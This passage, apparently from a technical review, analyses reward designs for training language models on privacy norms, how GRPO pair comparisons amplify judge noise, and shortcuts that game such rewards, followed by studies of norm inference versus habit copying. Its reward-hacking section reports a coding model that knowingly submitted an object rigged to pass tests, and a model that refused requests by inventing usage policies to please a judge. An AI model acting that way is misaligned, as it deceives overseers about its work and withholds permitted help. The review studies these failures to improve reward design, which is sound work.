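All the rewards so far need someone to list in advance what the model may and may not share. A novel comes with no such list. Franchi and colleagues instead score the record that a model writes about a passage, and they compare it with the norms extracted from the same book. The total reward is a weighted sum, R = Σ w_i · R_i, with six components:

| Component | Weight | What earns the points |
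|---|---|---|
| Task clarity | 0.10 | A readable record in the right format (0.6), a field for whether information is shared (0.2) and high stated confidence (0.2) |
| Structural completeness | 0.05 | Specific entries for the sender, recipient and other parameters |
| Internal consistency | 0.05 | Fields that do not contradict each other |
| Context identification | 0.20 | A stated social setting that resembles one in the book's norms |
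| Coherence | 0.10 | A sender, recipient and type of information that also appear in the reasoning |
| Normative grounding | 0.50 | Norms and judgements that fit the book's norms, according to an LLM judge |

The consistency check catches contradictions, such as a record that reports no exchange of information but lists flows. It also checks that a flow with no established norm is marked inappropriate or ambiguous, in line with Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of existing norms. If a record reports no flows, the components for clarity, completeness and consistency score 0.6 when the extractor also found none and 0.1 when it found some. A separate judge prompt then supplies the grounding score.

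Normative grounding works one flow at a time. Take the flow in which Elizabeth Bennet tells Mr Collins plainly that she will not marry him. A program retrieves the three norms from *Pride and Prejudice* whose embeddings are closest to it, perhaps including one about how a woman should receive a proposal. The judge then scores three criteria:

g = 0.4 · awareness + 0.4 · governance + 0.2 · consistency

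Awareness measures whether the norms the model cites match any of the retrieved ones. Governance measures whether any retrieved norm regulates this kind of flow, regardless of what the model cited. Consistency measures whether the model's judgement of the flow, such as "appropriate", agrees with the governing norm. The program averages g over all the flows in the record, then subtracts a score computed against another book's norms. This subtraction is called contrastive scoring.

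A correct judgement counts for little in the reward. Consistency has a weight of 0.2 within a component weighted 0.5, so a correct judgement is worth 0.10, the same as task clarity. A record that misjudges every flow but is otherwise perfect would earn 0.90 before the contrastive subtraction. Yet an assistant at a clinic most needs to get this judgement right, since it determines whether the insurance details go into the message.

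The governance criterion carries twice as much weight, though the model has limited control over it. The judge does not use the cited norms for this criterion, so the model can raise its governance score only by reporting different flows or describing them differently. This may train the model to favour flows that the extractor happened to record norms about.

Retrieving only three norms also leaves about 60% of flows with no governing norm among those retrieved, so the judge has nothing relevant to compare the model's judgement with. Franchi and colleagues tried retrieving between one and twenty norms, and the judge considered 80% of flows governed with twenty, compared with 40% with three. They chose three as the best balance between keeping the norms close to the flow and preserving context. Retrieving more would cover more flows, but would also make it easier for a vaguely worded norm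 to be matched.

The reward weights were set after pilot runs, with more weight given to the components whose scores varied most between answers to the same prompt. This makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of answers. It also explains the low weights on the format components, whose scores were already close to the maximum after SFT. But scores can vary because the answers differ or because the judge is inconsistent, and the pilot runs cannot distinguish between these causes. The rule could therefore have given half the total weight to the component that the judge scored least consistently.

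### Two answers per prompt

The size of the groups makes this noise more serious. Franchi and colleagues have the model write only two answers to each prompt, whereas Lan and colleagues use sixteen. Suppose the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher and d the gap between them. The mean lies halfway, so the answers are d/2 above and d/2 below it, and the standard deviation is also d/2. The advantages are therefore

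A₁ = (d/2) / (d/2) = +1 and A₂ = (−d/2) / (d/2) = −1

The gap cancels out. Some programs compute the standard deviation slightly differently and get ±0.71, but that is still the same for every gap. A larger group keeps some information about the size of a difference:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.40 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.90 and 0.89 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.40 | +0.59, +0.59, +0.55 and −1.73 |

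When only two answers are compared, a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.5. In a group of four with two answers that score 0.90, one that scores 0.89 and one bad answer, the 0.89 answer is reinforced almost as strongly as the top two, and the bad answer is clearly separated from the other three.

Errors in the judge's scores can easily produce a reward gap of 0.01. If the judge scores awareness at 0.75 for one answer and 0.70 for another equally good one, the total reward differs by 0.05 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.01, and training pushes the model towards the first answer at full strength. The contrastive step adds a second judge score to each answer, which can also be wrong.

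A binary reward avoids this, because a pair of equally good answers ties and has no effect on training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer is right and G is the group size. If a model is right 80% of the time, 68% of pairs tie, compared with about 3% of groups of sixteen. Pairs therefore waste many prompts under a binary reward, but they do no harm. When a judge gives graded scores, exact ties are rarer, and small scoring errors can decide pairs that should tie.

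Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, so they slow learning down without pushing it in any particular direction. But if the judge consistently favours norms written in a certain style, even slightly, pairwise comparisons push the model towards that style with updates as large as those for a real difference in quality.

Small groups need less compute, which matters here because the judge has to assess every flow in every answer, but they can also make learning less efficient. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 answers and found that models learned most from the same number of samples with the largest groups, although smaller groups were better when compute was limited. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also found faster learning with larger groups, because they give a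 better estimate of what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Both papers used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so pairs may slow learning even more when the judge is noisy.

Another remedy would be to use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A real difference of 0.5 then gives advantages of ±0.25 and a gap of 0.01 gives ±0.005, so the real difference counts fifty times as much.

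Franchi and colleagues' training records are compatible with a noise problem but don't prove one. In the main run, the average reward stayed near 0.40. The researchers attribute this to the contrastive penalty, and when they halved the penalty, the reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.50. Any noise therefore did not completely prevent the model from improving on the reward.

They also trained with simpler versions of the reward, adding one part at a time. The compliance column is the macro F1 score on HIPAA cases, where one case is worth about 0.9 points.

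| Reward | Compliance | PrivacyLens adjusted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (SFT only) | 73.3 | 27.4 |
| Clarity, completeness and consistency | 77.1 | 27.4 |
| The same, plus context identification | 75.3 | 26.7 |
| The same, plus coherence | 77.4 | 28.2 |
| The full reward, with normative grounding | 76.1 | 27.1 |

The judge supplies half of the full reward, but adding it brought no measurable benefit on these two tests. The four trained versions differ by two or three HIPAA cases and less than two points of leakage. The three format components also did surprisingly well alone, given that they hardly varied after SFT. Many of the updates must therefore have come from tiny reward differences that the division enlarged, and some of the apparent gain in compliance may be luck.

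### Where each design fits

Keyword matching suits tasks like booking an appointment, where someone can say in advance what the recipient needs. It takes very little compute, and anyone can check a score by looking for the words in the message. It also does well on leakage for such a simple method. On PrivacyLens, Franchi and colleagues found that 24.1% of the helpful answers from Lan and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model leaked, compared with 26.7% for their own best model. However, only 83.2% of the Lan model's answers were helpful, compared with 97.4% for the Franchi model, and the two models started from different versions of Qwen.

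The strict reward from Cheng and colleagues makes the most sense where a single disclosure does lasting harm that no amount of helpfulness can make up for, as when a lawyer's assistant names a client. The developer needs a judge that rarely raises false alarms, and should check the trained model with a judge other than the one that supplied the reward.

The case for the six-part reward is that people can read and dispute the norms behind it. They can't see from a keyword list or a leak count why an item is restricted. The reward also works when nobody has sorted the information beforehand. To make better use of these advantages, the judgement of each flow would have to count for more than a tenth of the total reward, and training would need larger groups or no division by the standard deviation.

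## Shortcuts that earn the reward without following the norm

Every reward design described so far gives some credit for normative proxies. The table lists six of them.

| Shortcut | Where it earns reward | Why it often accompanies norm-following |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a restricted item | Keyword matching | A message that keeps a secret doesn't contain the secret's keywords |
| Withholding everything | Rewards that mainly penalise leaks | Discreet people often say little |
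| Reporting high confidence | Task clarity | People who know a norm well are usually sure of it |
| Repeating names in the reasoning | Coherence | Sound reasoning mentions the people involved |
| Declaring that no information was exchanged | Normative grounding, through a separate judge | Many passages really contain no exchange |
| Citing a very general norm | Normative grounding | General norms are usually true |

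Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training drifts towards such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Their survey groups exploits by target: surface features such as length and flattery, unchecked reasoning, a judge's weaknesses, or the tests and logs of the computer system in which the model acts. High stated confidence is a surface feature, names scattered through the reasoning exploit the lack of checks on it, and an all-purpose norm exploits the judge's weaknesses.

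### Paraphrase and silence

The keyword reward used by Lan and colleagues cannot detect paraphrases, so a model can avoid the penalty by rewording restricted items, though their results on PrivacyLens suggest that the models learned more than this. The same reward gives a score of 0 to a model that says nothing. Training therefore reinforces silence whenever the average attempt scores below 0, which happens when the model reveals a larger share of the restricted items than of the required ones.

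Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, designed a reward with both shortcuts in mind. In their system, a small model on the user's own device rewrites each request before sending it to a more powerful remote model. A peanut allergy should stay in a request for hiking snacks and come out of a request for a script that renames files. The reward is

R = −1, if the rewrite is empty or reveals a restricted item

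R = ρ^α · min(1, exp(1 − n / n*)), otherwise

Here ρ is the share of essential items that the rewrite keeps, and α is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes the first few items count most. The rewrite's length is n, and n* is the length of a reference rewrite that a stronger model wrote in advance. To catch paraphrases, the program treats an item as revealed if all its main words appear or if a score for similarity in meaning passes a threshold. The length factor discourages the model from padding the rewrite with harmless text to cover more essential items. A rewrite twice as long as the reference keeps only exp(−1), or about 37%, of its reward.

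A model that can't yet tell which items are essential is still safer saying almost nothing than giving any answer that might leak information. An answer like "Please help me with this" earns 0, while an empty one earns −1.

The paraphrase problem may also have persisted without showing up in the results. After training, Huang and colleagues measure leakage with the same two matching methods that the reward uses. If the model learned to write paraphrases that escape both methods, its measured leak rate would fall even though it still leaked information. Huang and colleagues' evidence on usefulness is stronger, because it comes from comparing final answers and from medical questions with known correct options.

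### Looking sure and looking thorough

Under the six-part reward of Franchi and colleagues, the model rates its confidence in each information flow from 1 to 10, and a higher rating earns more whether or not its record of the flow is right. A model that always reports 10 therefore gains a little each time. The rating is worth at most 0.02 of the total reward, and raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.01, but in a group of two responses that difference can decide which one scores higher.

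A common remedy is to subtract (p − o)² from the reward, where p is the model's stated probability that its judgement is right, and o is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that always claimed certainty would then lose a full point for each mistake. But this penalty requires a source of correct judgements, and the only one available here is the extractor.

Coherence requires only that certain details from the record also appear in the reasoning. "Elizabeth tells Mr Collins of her refusal" meets this requirement without giving any reason for the judgement. Reasoning that a flow is inappropriate can also meet it, even when the record then labels the flow appropriate. Franchi and colleagues give this kind of contradiction as a reason for adding reinforcement learning after SFT, but the coherence check, which is meant to tie the reasoning to the record, cannot detect it.

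### Norms that fit any society

Normative grounding carries half the total weight, so a shortcut there matters more. The judge checks whether a cited norm has the same meaning as a norm retrieved from the book, and the wording can differ. A model could cite "people should be careful with private information" for a passage from any of the ten novels, and a lenient judge might accept it as a match for a much more precise norm.

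Franchi and colleagues try to prevent this with contrastive scoring. The judge scores each answer against norms from the right book and again against norms from another book, which the program picks at random. The grounding score is

R_ground = clamp(r_correct − λ · r_wrong, 0, 1)

where r_correct and r_wrong are the two scores, averaged over the flows in the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The clamp turns any negative result into 0 and would cap any result above 1.

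Suppose one answer cites the general norm about private information, and another cites a norm about who may announce an engagement. The first answer matches the right book very well, but it also matches the wrong book fairly well. The second is less certain to match the right book, but it hardly matches the wrong one.

| Answer | Right book | Wrong book | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
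| General norm | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Specific norm | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

In this case, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 reduces the general answer's advantage but doesn't remove it. The two answers score equally when 0.90 − 0.60λ = 0.65 − 0.25λ, at a λ of about 0.71, and the general answer scores lower above that.

The drawback is that the model earns little for citing a norm that two societies share, even when it cites the norm correctly. For example, a confidant should keep a secret in both *Pride and Prejudice* and *Middlemarch*. If the judge scores that norm at 0.90 for the right book and 0.85 for the other, the model earns 0.05 at λ = 1. Yet an assistant that handles medical records needs norms about confidentiality far more often than norms about marriage engagements.

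The size of the loss also depends on which wrong book the program picks. The norms of the nineteenth-century social novels are close to one another in meaning, while those of *1984* and *Alice in Wonderland* are the most distant from the rest. An answer about *Pride and Prejudice* will therefore usually lose more when the program compares it with *Middlemarch* than with *1984*. The scoring is "per-completion", which suggests that the program picks a wrong book separately for each answer. If so, two identical answers to the same prompt can receive different rewards, and in a group of two, training will push the model towards one of them at full strength. Using the same wrong book for both answers would avoid this without extra computation.

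Franchi and colleagues introduced contrastive scoring to discourage the model from memorising the norms of particular books. The formula seems poorly suited to that aim. A memorised rule about telescreens from *1984* might score 0.90 on the right book and 0.05 on the wrong one, for a final score of 0.85, higher than either answer in the table. The training passages include the characters' names, which make the book easy to recognise. Contrastive scoring penalises a model that cites the same vague norm everywhere, but rules that hold in only one book score highest.

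### What a flat reward curve means

When Franchi and colleagues trained their main model, the average total reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.50 at λ = 0.5 but stayed flat at λ = 1. The two reward curves separated after about step 30. The researchers suggest that the stronger penalty at λ = 1 kept the model from exploiting "easy normative alignments".

Their reading is plausible, but a flat curve has other explanations. Suppose the average answer initially scores 0.50 on the right book and 0.30 on the wrong one. The table shows the grounding score after several possible changes.

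| What happens in training | Right book | Wrong book | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Cited norms become more general | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Cited norms become more specific | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The model cites the right norms more often | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

At λ = 1, the score stays flat if the model learns nothing or if the norms become more general, which the penalty should prevent. Both kinds of real improvement would have raised the score. If anything, the flat curve suggests that the model learned little about the particular book's norms, unless a fall in another component hid the gain. The rise at λ = 0.5 is equally hard to interpret, because the score rises by the same amount whether the norms become more general or more specific.

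The stronger penalty may also have slowed learning by adding noise. If the judge's errors on the two books are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the difference is (1 + λ²)σ². It rises from 1.25σ² at λ = 0.5 to 2σ² at λ = 1, an increase of 60%. With two answers per group, the worse answer gets the higher reward more often as noise increases.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers could save copies of the model at intervals during both runs and test them on a novel that neither run used. They would report the right-book and wrong-book scores separately, use a judge from a different model family, and have people check a sample. If both scores rise together at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 1, the stronger penalty blocked general norms. If neither score moves at λ = 1, that model learned less. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the curves differ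 by chance.

Detecting this kind of failure requires a measure separate from the reward, because the reward can stay high while the model fails at the intended task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Early in training, the model sorted the list when a task asked for a sorted list. By step 140, it submitted an object programmed to count as equal to anything, and wrote in its reasoning that this would pass the tests but did not solve the problem.

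### Declaring that no information was exchanged

During reinforcement learning, Franchi and colleagues' model reported no information flow in about 80–85% of its answers, with either penalty. This is the most worrying figure in their training records, because only half the training passages lacked flows.

Some of these declarations must be wrong. Even if the model answered "none" for every passage without flows, those passages account for only 50 of the 80 percentage points. The other 30 come from the half of the passages where the extractor found flows, so the model missed all the flows in at least 60% of that half. If it answered "none" for 85% of all passages, the minimum rises to 70%. The extractor probably overlooked many flows, so the true figures are likely higher.

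Whether the model was gaming the reward depends on what "none" earned. Under the fixed scores for clarity, completeness and consistency, "none" earns 0.6 when right and 0.1 when wrong, so a model that always gives that answer would average 0.35 over a balanced set. A well-formed record with flows scores close to 1. These fixed scores therefore give the model no reason to overlook flows and, if anything, encourage it to invent them, because a well-formed record of an imaginary flow outscores a correct "none".

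But the three components together carry only 0.20 of the weight. Normative grounding carries 0.50. To score it, a separate judge reads the passage and the retrieved norms and gives a coverage score from 0 to 1 for whether the passage contains flows that those norms govern. Franchi and colleagues do not explain how this score becomes a reward. Subtracting it from 1 would be sensible, because "none" would then earn most when the passage has nothing to report. If the program used the score directly, "none" would earn most for the passages where it is most wrong.

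Even the sensible method leaves an opening, because the three retrieved norms often include none that governs the flow. Take a passage full of gossip for which the program happens to retrieve three norms about dress. The coverage judge should answer that the passage contains no flows governed by these norms, and "none" then earns all the grounding points:

False "none": 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.52

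Correct record of the gossip: 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50

The first line assumes that "none" earns nothing for context identification or coherence, though the researchers don't describe how they score such answers on these components. The second assumes full marks on the five components other than grounding, which earns nothing because no retrieved norm applies. So a model that overlooks the gossip can score slightly higher than one that records it perfectly. The shortcut works only for some passages, because a false "none" earns almost nothing when a retrieved norm governs the flow.

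The distribution of rewards is compatible with this shortcut but doesn't prove it. Early in the λ = 0.5 run, rewards clustered around 0.1 and 0.65; later, most were between 0.6 and 0.7. Franchi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to avoid poor answers. But by the same arithmetic, a correct "none" earns 0.62, so a model could also reach the upper cluster by reporting nothing, if the coverage judge agrees.

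One published curve also conflicts with the description of the reward. It shows the consistency score staying near 1.0 throughout training, but if 80% of answers were "none" and earned at most 0.6 for consistency, the average could not have exceeded 0.68. Either the curve leaves out the "none" answers or the program scored them differently than described.

The model clearly failed to report many flows, and the reward may have encouraged this, but the available evidence doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the reward. The researchers say where the "none" rate settled but not what it was after SFT, so reinforcement learning may have raised it or left it unchanged. They don't give separate rates for passages with and without flows, or the coverage scores for wrong answers. Besides these figures, reading fifty passages where the model and the extractor disagreed would help to settle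 the question.

The high rate of "none" answers also limited what the model could learn. With 80% "none" answers and two answers per prompt, at least 60% of the pairs must have been two "none" answers. Both answers in such a pair get the same fixed rewards. The coverage judge is given only the passage and the norms, not the answers, so any difference between its two scores is due to chance, or to the draw of a wrong book if the program applies the contrastive penalty here too. The pair therefore either ties and has no effect on the model, or pushes it in a random direction. This could explain the flat curve regardless of the penalty's strength.

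In an assistant, this habit could lead to too much disclosure, whereas excessive caution leads to too little. A model that withholds everything still treats its message to the clinic as a disclosure, but one that has learned to classify its messages as involving no exchange of information may not apply the norms at all, and may send the insurance details along with the rest.

### Length, flattery and lenient judges

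Longer answers are a common sign of reward hacking, and Franchi and colleagues checked for them. Average length stayed at about 700–750 tokens in both runs, apart from a brief rise around steps 55–75 at λ = 0.5. This is good evidence against padding. Length is a poor test for the other shortcuts, because an all-purpose norm takes no more words than a precise one, and writing a confidence of 10 takes hardly more text than writing 5. The average also mixes short "none" records with longer ones, so a change in either could go unnoticed.

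Padding did appear in a direct test of rubric-based rewards, in which a judge marks an answer against a list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three other models rejected.

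With the weaker judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) similarly found that, within one model family, weaker judges were gamed faster.

In about a fifth of the wrongly credited criteria in the rubric experiment, the judge accepted an answer for being on the right topic even though it didn't make the required claim. An all-purpose norm has the same fault. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested other candidate judges, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. In 37% of its medical judgements, that model credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in only 1% it rejected one that the panel credited. Franchi and colleagues name Qwen3-32B as their reward judge in one place and Qwen2.5-32B in another. Neither is the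 model in that test, so the 37% error rate doesn't apply to them, but a judge nearly that lenient would accept many vague norms.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of the questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4% when judging without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors. The six-part reward for the novels has a similar bias, since most of its points depend on what a record contains.

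Models can also learn to earn reward by praising their own output. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges which score an answer without reasoning first were easy to game. But a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its own refusal appropriate. This worked on other judges too. On a creative writing benchmark, the model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

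That strategy combines withholding everything with citing a made-up norm. For example, an assistant could refuse to book an appointment by citing a confidentiality rule that doesn't exist. The method of Franchi and colleagues has an advantage here, because its judge compares cited norms with norms from the source and might catch an invented one.

Some shortcuts emerge much sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known preferences in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature. They also used odds ratios to measure how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

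| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

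In both tasks, the features that went with good answers came to dominate first. Two further runs showed no hacking. Six cases with one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that normative proxies are especially easy for a model to learn, because such proxies accompany norm-following by definition. The results also suggest that the runs on the novels, whose late-training figures come from about the ninetieth reward calculation, may have been too short for slower shortcuts to appear, although steps in different experiments are not directly comparable.

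A model must also produce a shortcut occasionally before training can reinforce it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge accepted any mathematics answer that lacked the required box around the result. One model began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned credit. Another, which the researchers had not primed to leave out the box, omitted it only five times in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. By contrast, "No information was exchanged" was common from the start, because SFT had already taught the model to write it for half of the training passages.

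Researchers have proposed fixes that apply during or before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model can't rely on the same ones throughout. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. A stronger judge's scores on new questions rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins.

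The reward for the novels would benefit from a simple check of the second kind. Someone could write a few dozen deliberately empty answers, some claiming that no information was exchanged and others citing an all-purpose norm with a confidence of 10, and score them alongside careful answers to the same passages. If any empty answer scored higher than a careful one, the reward would need to be fixed before training.

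## Testing whether a model has learned the norm or only copies behaviour

Even a carefully designed reward leaves open what a model learns from it. Suppose every discreet receptionist in the training examples leaves out insurance details and also signs off with "in strict confidence". A model that does both may have learned the norm, or it may copy whatever discreet receptionists do. Researchers can test which by including both a norm that a community enforces and habits that nobody enforces. Here, a receptionist who sends the insurance details gets into trouble, while one who drops the sign-off does not. Normative competence is the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to act on them. A model with this ability should follow the norm and need not copy the habit. Copying the habit as well is called over-imitation, a term from research on children.

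### A debate with a hidden norm

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built this test around a debate between language models. The models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Two of them, both copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, are established members of the community and know its hidden norm. The newcomer, a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, does not. If the newcomer's last message satisfied the norm, the members share their reasoning, which tends to improve the newcomer's accuracy. If it didn't, they reply only "No response." Over a run of 50 questions, the newcomer starts by watching and gradually takes part more.

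The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and another replaces "and" with the invented word "drendal". A model that keeps a medical secret may have learned to do so in its original training, but it could not have learned the "drendal" rule there.

The simplest of the five newcomer designs has only a memory of earlier discussions. The other four add an editor, a second and often stronger model that revises the newcomer's draft before the members read it.

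| Design | What the model receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The last ten discussions | Writes its answer as usual |
| Direct Edit | Transcripts of the members' debates | Edits the draft to match the members' way of communicating |
| Infer + Edit | The same transcripts | States the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | The transcripts and the newcomer's rejected messages | States the rule that separates the two, then edits |
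| Theory of Mind | The members' and the newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, combines the estimates into a rule, then edits |

With memory alone, the newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, and even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed to follow the norms. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a component dedicated to norms. But the newcomer's instructions contain no mention of a norm, only a request to find constructive ways of restarting a dialogue when others won't engage. The memory-only newcomer therefore has to realise that a norm exists before it can look for one, whereas most of the editors' instructions state that there is one.

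Direct Edit did best, satisfying the norm 61% of the time on average. As the editor, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) averaged 68.5% across the designs, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3-8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 nano. Norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were the easiest, at 61%, and those that required an exact count were among the hardest, at 17%.

Some failures probably come from prompts that conflict with the norms. The Contrastive editor must produce plain text "with no special characters", yet about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. According to the Theory of Mind prompts, the norm does not concern message length, but two of the norms cap the number of words.

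Direct Edit's success also shows why a test with only one regularity to find is too easy. The editor is told to match the patterns in the transcripts and isn't asked for a norm. When the norm is the only unusual pattern, the editor can succeed by matching every pattern.

### Copying habits along with the norm

In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the norm was to include the lightning bolt, and the habits were using a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Wynn and colleagues counted the newcomer's message as over-imitation if it contained any of these habits.

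The combinations of editor and design that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The two designs that direct attention to the members' refusals, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, reduced copying somewhat but did not stop it.

The comparison between habits and norms is less striking than it sounds, because it sets one norm against several habits. Suppose a model follows the norm in 40% of its messages and copies each of three habits in 40%, all independently. At least one habit will then appear in 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of its messages. Some of the matches may also be accidental, since an answer about geometry or trade could easily contain the word "side".

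Editing skill can also explain why scores for following norms and copying habits rise together. An editor that can't reliably insert a symbol will score low on both, and a skilful one can score high on both. But a skilful editor that recognised the norm would still have left the habits out.

The rules that the editors wrote down are better evidence, because they don't depend on editing skill. In the run with the lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind editor wrote that every response must contain all four features. It also gave them functions, such as using the lightning bolt to mark paragraphs and the star to mark secondary points. Its instructions were to look for what was present in every member's response, which should have excluded the habits of individuals. In another run, where the norm required a star, the Contrastive editor missed the star and wrote that all responses must include "velmish",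 which was a habit and not the norm.

### When copying has a price

Copying everything can be a sensible policy for a newcomer, because an unnecessary star does no harm while a missing lightning bolt means exclusion from the debate. Wynn and colleagues therefore tested whether models would become more selective when the habits took up much of a response. They limited responses to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the editor about the limit. They then gave members habits such as setting out at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning or opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which takes up roughly half of the 200 words.

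Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of editor and design. With Gemma 4 as the editor, both fell by more than half in every design. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the norm and the answer.

The two drops are not independent evidence, because a newcomer that breaks the norm loses access to the others' reasoning, so its accuracy would fall even if it had plenty of words left.

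The word limit may also explain part of the decline. The newcomer's ordinary instructions already asked for fewer than 200 words, but in the test this request became a cap, which the editor was told about. A capped response can lose its ending, and if the ending contained the chosen answer or a required closing word, the newcomer would fail without having copied anything. The habits changed at the same time as the limit, so separating the causes would take two further runs: one with the cap and no habits, and one with the changed habits and no cap.

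Wynn and colleagues point out that the drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment, as their explanation predicts. However, those combinations had also followed the norm most often, so their rate had more room to drop. Counting the sonnets the newcomers wrote would give better evidence than either argument. Most likely, continued copying caused much of the drop and the cap caused an unknown share of it.

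Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also copy unnecessary actions, but selectively. In the experiments that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) review, a child watches an adult obtain a reward by performing a necessary action and an unnecessary one. Most children copy both. When a puppet then leaves out the unnecessary action, children often object that it made a mistake. They apparently copy the action because they have inferred, mistakenly, that it is a norm that applies to everyone.

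Evidence is mixed on whether children stop copying when it has a drawback. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, list five earlier studies in which young children copied less faithfully when there was a drawback and two in which they continued. In one of the five, copying would have destroyed someone else's belongings. In their own experiment, children aged four to six watched an adult build a small tower from marshmallows and sticks and then take home only the marshmallow on top. A child who copied this exactly would get one marshmallow out of five. Children who had heard that the adult was "building a tower" tended to copy the whole sequence and give up the other four marshmallows. Those who had heard "collecting marshmallows" also stacked the materials, but then found their own way to collect more.

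Children's selectivity therefore depends on what they think the activity is for. The models' task had a clear purpose, to answer the question and stay in the debate, so the comparison is still unfavourable to them. But people can also copy a needless action even when it puts them at a real disadvantage, so a single failure to leave one out doesn't prove that a learner doesn't understand norms.

### A more favourable result in a grid world

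*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less confusion between norms and habits in a stronger model. The newcomer has an errand to complete on a grid laid out as a café, a bank or another public place. Whenever an agent breaks the hidden norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. For eight norms that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already followed perfectly, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no penalty. The others all left by the same door if the norm was about how to move, and paused after every step if it was about which doors, seats or areas to use.

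GPT-5.6 Sol still completed every task without a violation for six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. The two norms on which it did worse both forbid using a particular door. For one of them, the model took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

| | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
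| Model that infers the norm | Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 nano or Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the habit | Individual members | All the other agents |
| Penalty | No reply to the whole message | A red cross right after the offending move |
| Whose violations the model observes | Only the newcomer's | Every agent's |
| Norms | Drawn from a list of 48 | Eight that the model had already mastered |
| Result counted | Messages that contain any habit | Tasks completed without a violation |

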